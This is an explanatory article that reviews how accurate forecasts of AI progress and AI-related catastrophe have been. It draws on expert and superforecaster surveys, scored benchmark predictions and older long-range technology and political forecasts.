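Experts and superforecasters both gave even odds that such an event, if it happened, would come by 2035. That implies a roughly one-in-three chance within about nine years. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, forecasters most often expected the cause to be a cyberattack or an error that AI introduced into critical infrastructure, and military systems were the next most common answer. Someone could expect all of this without believing that AI will ever turn against humanity.

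The experts thought the likelihood of a global catastrophe depended heavily on how fast AI improves by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical work.

| Median expert's chance of a global catastrophe from AI | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% |
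| By 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Both forecasts for 2100 are below the 12% that the XPT's AI experts gave in 2022 without assuming rapid progress. The forecast for the slow scenario is about the same as the superforecasters' 2.13%. The two surveys asked different people, and LEAP's panel includes many economists and policy specialists, so the lower forecasts don't show that experts have become calmer. They do suggest that expert opinion depends a good deal on which experts an organiser recruits, and that the XPT may have overstated the divide between experts and superforecasters. In LEAP's eighth wave, covered in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the two groups also gave similar dates for AGI.

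LEAP's experts expected rapid AI progress to cause harm short of catastrophe. They forecast that Americans would report $70 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2031 if progress was rapid, and $46 billion if it was slow. Eight of the world's ten largest economies are democracies, and the experts gave about a 25% chance that two of them would become authoritarian by 2040 if progress was rapid.

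### A frightened public and calm experts?

The public gave the lowest forecast for a major harm event, and only its estimate for extinction was unusually high. These results don't fit the simple view that the public is frightened of AI and experts are calm.

The institute's summary of the ninth wave includes catastrophe forecasts only from experts, so the best comparison for the public is the Rethink Priorities poll, in which respondents put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 15%. LEAP's experts put the chance of a global catastrophe at only 10% even with rapid progress, although that category includes events that leave up to 90% of people alive.

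The groups differ most clearly in how steeply their estimates fall as the harm gets worse. For 2050, the median expert's estimate drops from 62% for a major harm event to 5% for a global catastrophe with rapid progress, a factor of about 12. The public's estimates fall only from 35% for a major harm event to 15% for extinction, a factor of little more than two, even though extinction is far worse than a global catastrophe. However, the poll allowed an extra 50 years for extinction. People may believe that an AI able to cause a serious disaster would probably go on to cause extinction. More likely, many of them use 15% to mean "unlikely but possible" and would give a similar number for any frightening event that they can't rule out.

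The public gives a higher estimate for extinction than experts do, even though it expects less of the technology. In LEAP's first three waves, the public forecast less AI progress than experts on 71% of comparable questions and more on 21%. The median expert expected AI to assist with 18% of US working hours in 2030, whereas the public expected 10%. On average, experts gave a 63% chance that by 2040 AI would matter at least as much as electricity or the car, and the public gave 43%.

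Better information about AI might not reassure people. LEAP's experts consider catastrophe about five times as likely by 2100 if progress is rapid, so a member of the public who adopted their view of AI's abilities would have more reason to worry. But she might also adopt experts' view of its benefits, and experts in Pew's survey were far more likely than the public to expect AI to help them personally. The institute chose benefits as the subject of LEAP's next wave.

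## How accurate have forecasts of AI progress been?

Since about 2021, AI has improved on tests faster than most forecasters expected, including both the experts and the superforecasters in the XPT. Earlier AI researchers have a reputation for overestimating how fast AI would progress. LEAP's experts think catastrophe is much more likely if progress is rapid, so someone who underestimates the pace of progress may also underestimate the risk.

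### Early predictions of human-level AI

In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. By 1985 they could do very little of it, and people still quote his prediction as proof that the field overpromises.

In 1972 the British researcher Donald Michie asked 67 computer scientists when a computer would show intelligence at the level of an adult human. Most chose a date at least 20 years away, and many thought it would take 50 years or more. Muehlhauser (2016) studied, for Open Philanthropy, the record of past forecasts after encountering the argument that people have repeatedly over-hyped AI and that we should adjust our current views to allow for it. Michie's survey is a reason to be careful with that argument, because a few bold predictions are easier to remember than many cautious ones.

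For *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected predictions of when human-level AI would arrive and reduced each to a single date. They found that the experts' dates contradicted each other and looked much like those of non-experts and those of past predictions that had already failed. The data also supported the joke that AI is always 15 to 25 years away, but not the joke that people predict AI will arrive just before they die.

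A forecast that always puts AI 20 years away contains almost no information about AI. The AI Impacts forecasts for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) have changed, with the expected wait falling from 38 years in the 2022 survey to 18 in the 2024 one. Although 18 years is inside Armstrong and Sotala's window, and researchers may just have arrived at the traditional answer, a 20-year drop in about two and a half years looks more like a reaction to events than a habit.

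### Which milestones came early

Forecasts for 2042 can't be scored yet, but in 2016 AI Impacts also asked researchers when AI would be able to do 32 narrower tasks, from folding laundry to writing a bestseller. Enough of the predicted dates have passed to be useful for judging accuracy. A task counted as feasible once one of the best-resourced labs could build a system to do it within a year if it chose to.

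The forecasts AI researchers made in 2016 look accurate. Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, estimated that the researchers had expected about nine of the 32 milestones to happen by 2023, and judged that ten had. Scott Alexander graded the same list in *Through a Glass Darkly* and found that the researchers had expected six milestones too early and six too late.

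The researchers who answered in 2022 did much worse. These are some of the median dates, with Alexander's judgement of when AI reached each milestone:

| Milestone | Reached | 2016 forecast | 2022 forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2019 | 2019 | 2027 |
| Write simple algorithms in Python | 2021 | 2026 | 2025 |
| Explain its moves in a computer game | 2022 | 2026 | 2031 |
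| Answer questions that have no settled answer | 2022 | 2026 | 2032 |
| Write a good high-school history essay | 2023 | 2023 | 2025 |
| Beat the best humans at Angry Birds | Not by 2023 | 2020 | 2024 |
| Fold laundry as well as people do | Not by 2023 | 2021 | 2027 |
| Match the best students in the Putnam mathematics contest | Not by 2023 | 2051 | 2027 |
| Prove theorems that top journals would publish | Not by 2023 | 2066 | 2037 |

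Alexander counted nine milestones that arrived earlier than the 2022 group expected and none that arrived later. Some of the nine had already happened before the survey. An AI beat a World Series of Poker champion in 2019, for example, but the 2022 group still expected that milestone to take another five years. ChatGPT reached five more about three months after the survey closed, which the researchers had expected to take four to ten years.

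Alexander suspects that respondents in both years chose a length of time that sounded right, such as five or ten years for a task of medium difficulty. "Six years from now" was a good answer in 2016 but a terrible one in 2022. If respondents had only been guessing this way, their dates would have moved six years later between the surveys, and if they had held fixed views about when things would happen, the dates wouldn't have moved at all. The median milestone moved three years later, halfway between the two, so the 2016 group's success may have been partly luck.

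The scores also suggest that researchers in 2016 judged the overall pace much better than they judged individual tasks. Levermore gives their forecasts a Brier score of 0.19 in one published version of his analysis and 0.21 in another. Someone who knew nothing about the tasks and gave each a 28% chance (nine out of 32) would have scored slightly worse, at about 0.22. Levermore's method is a little unfair to the researchers because he rounded most of their probabilities down. When he shuffled their dates at random among the tasks, the score worsened to 0.31, so they probably knew something about which tasks were easier. For the 2022 group, Alexander puts the correlation between the expected and actual order of the tasks at only 0.1 to 0.2.

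According to Levermore, AI progressed faster in writing and coding than the 2016 group expected, and slower in games and robotics. The results for games may be misleading, because the forecasts were about what a top lab could do if it tried, and after 2020 the top labs had higher priorities than mastering games like Angry Birds. Grading is also subjective. Alexander counts two milestones, transcribing accented speech and reconstructing a scene from video, as reached when he scores the 2016 forecasts but as unreached when he scores those from 2022.

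It is too early to score most of the 2023 forecasts. Grace and colleagues report that researchers that year expected most of 39 tasks to become feasible within ten years. They expected an AI to need 17 years to wire a new house, 19 to research and write a good machine-learning paper, and 22 to produce publishable theorems. Of the 32 tasks also in the 2022 survey, 21 had moved earlier and 11 later. The average shift was one year earlier, a modest revision after a year in which ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out. The forecasts for mathematics look the most doubtful, because AI systems performed at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Olympiad problems resemble those in the Putnam contest, which the researchers surveyed in 2016 had not expected AI to manage until 2051. However, solving set problems is easier than finding new theorems worth publishing.

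### The scored XPT questions

The XPT is a better test than the milestones because both experts and superforecasters took part and its questions had clearer criteria. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had resolved. They covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had put on what then happened on four AI benchmarks:

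| Benchmark | What it tests | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Competition mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice questions in dozens of subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | Understanding of long passages | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Mathematical Olympiad | Gold-level performance by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Multiplying the superforecasters' four probabilities gives about one in 32,000. That would be damning if the benchmarks were independent, but the same improvement in language models raised the scores on all of them, so this is closer to one big surprise than to four. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), professional forecasters had also underestimated progress on MATH and MMLU in a contest that the machine-learning professor Jacob Steinhardt ran in mid-2021. They underestimated progress again in his follow-up contest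 for 2023, and experts underestimated it by even more.

In the XPT, experts predicted AI progress more accurately than superforecasters did, but they may have been more optimistic about technology in general rather than better informed. They were also more optimistic about climate technology, where their forecasts were less accurate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. People who work on a technology probably tend to be optimistic about it, which makes their forecasts more accurate when it advances quickly.

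Across all 38 questions, the errors roughly cancelled out. The most and least accurate groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The educated members of the public were 1.82 standard deviations less accurate than the median participant, roughly the distance from the 50th percentile to the 3rd.

Individually, the experts and superforecasters still failed to beat two simple rules that require no knowledge of the subject being forecast. One is to predict that a quantity will stay where it is (the "no-change" rule), and the other is to predict that it will keep moving as it has been (trend extrapolation). If the best AI scored 40% on a test last year and 50% this year, the no-change forecast for next year is 50% and the trend forecast is 60%.

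The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly. On such questions, further thought mostly gives forecasters more chances to make mistakes. The no-change rule must have failed badly on the AI benchmarks, where scores rose a great deal. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which gave weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but not that it beat the trend rule. Combining forecasts reduces errors that differ from person to person, but not errors that nearly everyone shares, such as expecting AI to improve more slowly than it does.

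Trends also have limits, because a particular ability can appear suddenly even while overall performance rises steadily. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of models becoming much better at adding large numbers once people prompted them to work step by step. Researchers disagree about how unpredictable such jumps are. Steady average progress may do little to reassure someone worried about a specific dangerous ability.

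The scores don't show whose long-range forecasts to trust, because the correlations between short-run accuracy and estimates of risk by 2100 were all close to zero. But with only 38 questions, a person's score is partly luck, which would hide a modest correlation.

Other XPT questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

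### A missed warning in biology

Underestimating AI's progress on a mathematics benchmark does no harm by itself. The Forecasting Research Institute found a more worrying mistake when it surveyed 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 superforecasters for a study released in 2025.

The median expert put the chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people at 0.3% a year. The estimate rose to 1.5% a year if AI reached certain levels of performance, such as matching teams of expert virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory problems. Over ten years, those rates amount to risks of about 3% and 14%. The experts and the superforecasters thought AI wouldn't reach those levels of performance until at least 2030. Research by the institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, indicated that AI had already reached some of them.

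Taken literally, the experts' answers implied that the risk had already risen fivefold without their noticing. This is stronger evidence of too little concern than any benchmark score, because the experts had said in advance what the result would mean.

But the experts could reasonably lower their 1.5% estimate. If they expected only a very dangerous system to pass a test, and then an ordinary chatbot passed it, they might decide that the test was easier than it looked. They should then say what evidence would convince them next time. The experts also thought that screening orders of synthetic DNA and similar material, together with safeguards on the models, would bring the risk close to its original level.

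### LEAP's early results

Forecasts made since the XPT have often been too low as well, even though participants could learn from the earlier surprises. LEAP's fourth wave, which ran from 20 November to 20 December 2025, included a question about LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best AI to score 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%.

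Four years of expected progress came in a few weeks, but on a test with only 15 problems. According to a note below the article, the previous leading models had each solved one problem, for a total of three. GPT-5.2 solved five. That score is compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 12% and 62%, so the jump is evidence that the experts were too cautious, but it is a poor measure of how far off they were.

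The eighth wave, in April and May 2026, included questions about METR's time horizon. This is the length of software task, measured by how long a human expert needs, that an AI can complete at a given success rate. At an 80% success rate, the record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The Forecasting Research Institute reports median forecasts for the end of 2026 of 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model, with a horizon of 3.1 hours. With more than seven months of the year left, this was above the public's forecast and close to the other two.

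The panel also forecast when the horizon would reach eight hours, with medians of 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public. When the survey opened, the horizon had to double about two and a half times to reach eight hours, and the Mythos result accounted for one of those doublings.

LEAP's panellists have slowly raised their estimates of how important AI will be. In 2025 and again in 2026, they estimated its importance by 2040 on a scale where level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Among people who answered both times, the superforecasters' mean rose from 7.50 to 7.89, the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06, and the public's only from 7.18 to 7.25. The superforecasters started lower than the experts and moved further, as we'd expect if they were correcting the kind of mistake they made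 in the XPT.

People who update well shouldn't be able to predict the direction of their next revision. If a forecaster notices that every new model makes her shorten her timelines, she should shorten them now by as much as she expects to later. Forecast dates for HLMI have moved earlier in every AI Impacts round since 2016. With so few revisions, this could be chance, but it is at least a hint that researchers have been adjusting too little each time.

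The averages also hide strong disagreement. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* cites a LEAP question about whether, by 2040, AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of a short list of famous math problems. A quarter of experts gave it at least an 81% chance, and another quarter gave it 30% or less. Some LEAP experts must have forecast much better than others, so the institute plans to identify them and find out what else they believe.

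### Forecasts that ran ahead of events

Some forecasters have expected faster progress than occurred. The best-known recent example is *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI takes over AI research and becomes far more capable than humans within about three years. Its publisher, the AI Futures Project, later graded the predictions for 2025 and judged that progress on the measurable ones was about 65% as fast as predicted, while most of the qualitative ones were on schedule. At that pace, the events the scenario placed between April 2025 and the end of 2027 would take until about the spring of 2029. That delay is small compared with the decades that separate most forecasts of advanced AI.

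The scenario's lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had a good record before that. In 2021 he wrote a blog post describing what AI would be like in each year up to 2026, and the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2025) says he got nearly all of it right. Some of his dates were too late. For example, he expected the United States to restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024, but it did so in late 2022. His success is impressive, but many people wrote about the future of AI in 2021, and we are more likely to hear about those whose predictions held up. The 2025 predictions are a fairer test because he was already well known when he made them.

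Forecasts on the prediction site Metaculus have also moved later. In 2023 its users expected a "weakly general" AI in about 2026, but the site's July 2026 question list gave a date of August 2028. Alexander explains that this question requires a single system that can do well on the SAT, interpret ambiguous sentences, play video games, pass a Turing test (in which judges try to tell it from a human) and explain its choices. The delay is weaker evidence about AI progress than it seems, because one missing ability is enough to hold up the result, and someone also has to organise the test.

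Metaculus users have been somewhat less accurate about AI than about other subjects. Alexander cites an analysis of 1,373 yes-or-no questions, 56 of them about AI, that compared the site's forecasts with Laplace's rule of succession, a formula that uses only how often something has happened before. If an event has occurred *s* times in *n* opportunities, the rule gives it a probability of (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2) next time, so an event that has not occurred in eight opportunities gets a probability of one in ten. Metaculus beat the rule by 1.25 points on all questions and by 0.88 on AI questions. The advantage on AI was about 70% as big, though Alexander describes it as about half as big. Either way, people who forecast regularly do know something about AI, and 56 questions are too few to show that the subject is unusually hard to forecast.

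### Test scores and effects on the world

Perhaps forecasters underrate how well AI will do on tests and overrate how much it will change the world. A survey of 421 people at the start of 2025, run by the AI Digest, allows a rough check because it covered both. These people were not typical experts. Half of them expected HLMI by 2030, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with what happened:

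| Measure | When they answered | Forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; human experts = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annual revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
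| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

This group forecast the benchmarks well, and its only large error was on cybersecurity. So forecasters don't always underestimate test scores, and people who already believe in fast progress can forecast it a year ahead. But their success doesn't show that they are right about HLMI, because respondents who expected it by 2030 were no more accurate on the benchmarks than those who expected it later. Two people can agree about next year's scores and still disagree by decades about when machines will replace human workers, if one of them thinks high scores are weaker evidence that AI can do real work. RE-Bench, for instance, consists of tidy problems with quick feedback, whereas real AI research can involve millions of lines of code.

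The results for real-world effects don't fit the theory. Forecasters overestimated how many Americans would call technology the country's top problem, but they underestimated revenue by almost half. The starting revenue figure was out of date, but even tripling the true figure of about $6.4 billion gives only $19.2 billion. Revenue is much closer to a real-world effect than a test score is, though it isn't the same as usefulness, since customers may be paying for experiments they later abandon.

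The group's record on dangerous abilities was mixed. At the time, OpenAI rated the risk from its models in several areas as low, medium, high or critical. Respondents gave a 60% chance that the cybersecurity rating would rise from low to medium, a 65% chance of the same for the models' ability to act autonomously, and only a 30% chance that the rating for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons would rise from medium to high. All three rose. Many respondents had argued that AI wouldn't invent truly new threats, which seems to have been correct, but the rating could also rise if AI gave meaningful help to people with basic training. (OpenAI decides its own ratings, so these questions partly tested how cautious the company would be.)

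The 0.6% figure also shows how people rank the issue against other problems, which polls on public concern don't measure. In 2025, about half of Americans told Pew that they were more concerned than excited about AI, but fewer than one in a hundred named computers or technology as the country's most important problem. Forecasters who worried about AI had expected more people to share their priorities.

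A division between digital and physical tasks fits the evidence somewhat better. Forecasters have tended to underestimate what happens inside computers, such as writing, coding, mathematics and selling software subscriptions, and to overestimate what requires building or moving physical objects, such as laundry-folding robots, hydrogen plants and carbon capture. There are exceptions, including the computer games, and the physical examples are few. LEAP's forecast for autonomous vehicles will be a good test. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports that LEAP's median expert expects them to make 20% of US rideshare trips by the end of 2030, up from 0.27% in late 2024, while the public expects 12%. The share would have to double about once a year for six years to reach the experts' figure.

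## How accurate are forecasts made 10 to 20 years ahead?

Forecasts made 10 to 20 years ahead have a mixed record. Some forecasters have clearly beaten chance, mainly on slow political changes and information technology, but very few long-range forecasts have been fairly tested. Most scored AI forecasts covered less than ten years, whereas arguments about catastrophe usually concern 2050 or 2100. Older forecasts on other subjects are the best evidence on whether anyone can predict that far ahead.

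### Why so few can be scored

In 2019 Luke Muehlhauser looked for the track record of long-range forecasts to find out how far Open Philanthropy should rely on its own. He concluded in Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* that the organization could learn very little from past forecasting exercises.

Vague wording is one obstacle to judging whether old forecasts were accurate. One forecast from 1964 was that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, with no definition of how accurate they had to be to count as reliable. Another from the same year was that there would be a central data store with "wide access" by 1991. The internet might fit that description, but when it first did depends on whether "wide" means thousands, millions or billions of people.

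Some old forecasts are precise, mostly those about quantities that governments and scientists already measured. A 1980 forecast put the world's population in 2000 at 6.35 billion, and the real figure was about 6.1 billion. A 1972 forecast put carbon dioxide in the air in 2000 at 380 parts per million, and the real figure was about 370. That forecast was close on the total partly because most of the carbon dioxide was already there in 1972, when the level was about 327. The forecasters expected a rise of 53 parts per million, about a quarter more than the actual rise of about 43.

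Forecasters also rarely gave probabilities, which makes their calibration impossible to check. There is usually no simple rule or poll from the time to compare their forecasts with, so nobody can tell whether the questions were hard.

People also tend to remember the striking cases. Muehlhauser found that people who believe in long-range forecasting list a few prescient predictions, while skeptics list a few embarrassing ones. A fair test has to start with a full set of forecasts, chosen without regard to how they turned out.

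### Politics over 25 years

*Expert Political Judgment* (2005), by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, covered forecasts by 284 experts on subjects such as elections, economic growth and defence spending. Specialists struggled to predict better than people from other fields, or better than a rule that extrapolated base rates. They did do better than random guessing, although many people believe Tetlock found that experts predict no better than chimpanzees throwing darts.

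The book also contains almost nothing about forecasts ten years ahead. Its "long-term" forecasts mostly ran three to five years, according to Open Philanthropy, because only a few of the ten-year forecasts and none of the 25-year ones had come due by 2005.

The 25-year forecasts came due in 2022, and Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, finally scored them. In 1988 and 1997, Tetlock had asked small groups of forecasters (13 and 34 people) which of about 20 countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast which borders would change through secession, war or negotiation. The table gives Brier scores, where lower is better:

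| Subject and horizon | Base-rate rule | Non-specialists | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The base-rate rule gives every case a probability equal to the share of cases that actually changed. Nobody could have known that share in advance, so the rule is a hard benchmark to beat.

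Everyone's scores got worse over longer periods, partly because more countries change in 25 years than in five, which makes the questions harder even for the rule. Comparing the forecasters with the rule shows more clearly how their skill faded. On borders, their scores were about a third better than the rule's at five and ten years, but only about a tenth better at 25. Nuclear specialists kept much more of their advantage. Their score, where lower is better, was a third of the rule's at ten years and half of it at 25.

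The nuclear specialists were better than non-specialists at distinguishing the countries that would declare nuclear weapons from those that wouldn't. Over 25 years, they gave an average probability of 72% to the countries that did and 9% to those that didn't, compared with 52% and 13% from non-specialists. One forecaster wrote in 1997 that India and Pakistan were about to declare nuclear weapons and that North Korea was 5 to 10 years away. India and Pakistan tested weapons in 1998, and North Korea did so in 2006.

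Expertise gave no advantage in forecasting border changes. Tetlock and colleagues suggest this is because scientists understand how a country builds a nuclear bomb much better than anyone understands why countries break up. That explanation is plausible, but they came up with it after seeing the results.

We can't conclude much about forecasting in general from these results. Only three countries became declared nuclear powers, so the specialists' success depends on three cases. The researchers also deliberately chose subjects that change slowly, and left out countries such as Iceland that would have been too easy. They admit that this favoured the forecasters. On the other hand, the forecasters worked under poor conditions, spending about a minute on each country.

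Many forecasters also raised their estimates too little for longer periods, a mistake that matters for any long-range risk. If an event has a 10% chance of happening in each five-year period, the chance that it happens within 25 years is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. Most forecasters who started at 10% or more raised their estimates by less than this calculation requires, seemingly because they stayed too close to their first number.

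### Technology forecasts and the meaning of success

Studies of technology forecasts have reported success rates from 14% to 76%. Much of the difference probably comes from how the researchers defined success.

The low figure comes from Fye and colleagues (2013), who studied forecasts that named a year for a technological event. As Kott and Perconti explain in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (2018), the study counted a forecast as successful if its error was at most 30% of the time between the forecast and the predicted year. A forecast made in 1980 about 2000 could therefore be off by six years either way. About 38% of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14% of longer ones did. These figures understate the drop in accuracy, because the rule allowed larger errors for longer forecasts. However, Muehlhauser was not convinced by the random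 guesses that Fye and colleagues used for comparison, and a follow-up study he commissioned had enough problems that he advised against drawing major conclusions from it.

The high figure comes from Kott and Perconti's own study. They took 81 predictions about the technology of land warfare in 2020 from five works written in the 1990s, one of them a novel. Ten senior US Army scientists then judged how far each prediction had come true, and the average score was 0.76 out of 1.

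A prediction counted as true if anyone in the world had tested a finished system, put it on sale or fielded it experimentally by 2020. A weapon forecast in 1996 that appeared in 2005 would therefore have counted as a success, although Fye and colleagues would have called it a failure for arriving 15 years early. The list also contains contradictory predictions. One is that an aerial gunship will carry an electromagnetic gun and another is that no ground or air platform will, so one of them was almost sure to be right.

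The study's predictions about sensors, communications and other information technology scored 0.87, whereas those about weapons, armour and vehicles scored 0.65. Albright (2002) found a similar gap in forecasts made in 1967 about the year 2000. About 80% of the forecasts about computers and communications were right, but fewer than half of the others were. He suggested this was because computing was already improving and getting cheaper at a steady rate in 1967, which gave forecasters a trend to follow.

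Albright studied forecasts from *The Year 2000*, a book by the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener. About 45% of them were accurate. Muehlhauser thinks Kahn and Wiener were claiming 90% to 95% confidence, which would make them grossly overconfident. Holden Karnofsky, then one of Open Philanthropy's chief executives, replies that people can have real insight into the future and still be too sure of themselves. Both can be right, but a reader who accepted the book's confidence would have planned for many things that never happened.

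A success rate above 70% has also been reported outside technology. Parente and Anderson-Parente (2011) found that 13 of 18 forecasts about mental health care made in 1981 were right 30 years later. Someone tossing a coin would do at least that well about 5% of the time, so this is modest evidence of skill at best.

### Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein

Karnofsky also commissioned a new test of past predictions. He has argued that advanced AI could make this the most important century in history, and people often reply that nobody can predict so far ahead. In *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, he says it made sense to respond by checking people who had thought about the future but weren't famous for predicting it correctly. He chose Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein because he remembered that people call them the "Big Three" of science fiction.

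Arb Research spent about eight weeks collecting predictions from 475 pieces of the writers' nonfiction. These are the results for predictions at least 30 years ahead, leaving the ambiguous ones out of the percentages:

| Writer | Correct | Incorrect | Ambiguous | Share correct | Share correct among "difficult" ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 48% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 58% |
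| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 6% |

Asimov wrote in 1964 that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, and that people would read documents on the screens of their phones. He also expected vehicles to travel a foot or two above the ground. Karnofsky thinks Asimov's record is impressive, Clarke's is solid and Heinlein's is bad. He concludes that people should take forecasts about AI seriously even if they are only as good as Asimov's or as bad as Heinlein's.

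This conclusion depends on how hard the predictions were, and the study has no good way to measure that. Arb's scorers rated difficulty by guessing, decades later, how far each prediction departed from what people thought at the time. Asimov and Clarke both did slightly better on the "difficult" predictions than on the full set, which would be surprising if the ratings were accurate. The samples are small, so this could be chance, but hindsight may also have made some correct predictions seem bolder than they were.

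The scoring was subjective too. Most predictions had no date, so Arb gave them the average horizon of the same writer's dated ones. Heinlein predicted that a giant electronic "brain" would control all aircraft across a continent, and Arb marked this as correct until a reader objected. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer had a language model score predictions from one of Asimov's articles, and its scores matched Arb's in seven of ten cases. But he had adjusted his instructions to bring the scores closer to Arb's, so this is only weak evidence that an independent judge would agree with Arb.

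The choice of writers is not entirely neutral. Karnofsky excluded their fiction, but readers may regard these three as the "Big Three" partly because the futures in their stories aged well, which would leave out writers whose imagined futures soon looked silly.

The blogger Dan Luu reviewed futurists' predictions himself and reached the opposite conclusion. According to *Dan Luu futurist prediction methods and accuracy*, he considers their record "overall quite bad" and thinks it counts against present attempts to predict the distant future. A success rate of about 44% can't settle this dispute, because whether it is impressive depends on how bold and specific the predictions were.

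### Solar power and hydrogen

Energy costs make a better test because experts forecast them in numbers. Experts greatly underestimated how fast solar power would get cheaper. In *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, Way, Ives and colleagues (2022) collected 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of solar systems would fall between 2010 and 2020, all from the large models that inform climate policy. The projected decline averaged 2.6% a year and never exceeded 6%, but the actual decline was about 15% a year. At those rates, a system that cost $100 in 2010 would have cost $77 in 2020 under the average projection, but actually cost about $20.

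In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts for the energy transition*, Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) compared past cost forecasts for six energy technologies with actual costs in 2019. Experts did worse than two simple formulas, one assuming that costs fall by a fixed percentage each year and the other that they fall by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles. The formulas' ranges contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' ranges did. Both the experts and the formulas underestimated progress in almost every technology.

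The XPT's experts were far too optimistic about the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, so it would be wrong to conclude from solar that energy experts are generally too pessimistic about technology. The hydrogen forecast covered only about two years, however, so it is not evidence about accuracy over long horizons.

### How skill fades and which way errors lean

Most comparisons between short-range and long-range forecasts involve different people or different questions. The inventor Ray Kurzweil is a partial exception, because in 1999 he made predictions for both 2009 and 2019. According to Karnofsky, about as many of the 2009 predictions were false as were at least weakly true. Among the 2019 predictions, false ones outnumbered true ones by almost three to one. Kurzweil mostly expected too much too soon, and he could overestimate progress by more over twenty years than over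 ten.

Superforecasters' skill seems to fade slowly over short periods. In the tournaments where Tetlock's team identified them, they picked the more likely outcome about as well a year before a question closed as four months before. Ordinary forecasters did little better than chance a year ahead. Open Philanthropy notes that these results are compatible with superforecasters' accuracy declining "fairly slowly" over longer periods, but the results don't show that it does.

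Accuracy declined at different rates across the forecasts studied. Fye and colleagues found a sharp drop after ten years. Forecasts about borders lost most of their advantage as the horizon lengthened from 10 to 25 years, while those about nuclear weapons kept much of theirs. Forecasts held up best for subjects with a steady trend or a visible cause, such as population, computing, or a country that already had a weapons programme.

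Judging people by their published predictions exaggerates how often they expect too much change, because a researcher who starts with a list of predictions can count predicted inventions that never arrived, such as flying cars, but not inventions that nobody predicted. Kott and Perconti acknowledge that they left out unpredicted inventions, and that failing to foresee a weapon can be as serious as predicting one that never arrives.

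Tetlock's method partly avoids this problem because the researchers chose the countries and asked about all of them. Over 25 years, the forecasters overestimated the spread of nuclear weapons by about 6 percentage points and underestimated changes to borders by about 3. They showed no general tendency to predict too much or too little change.

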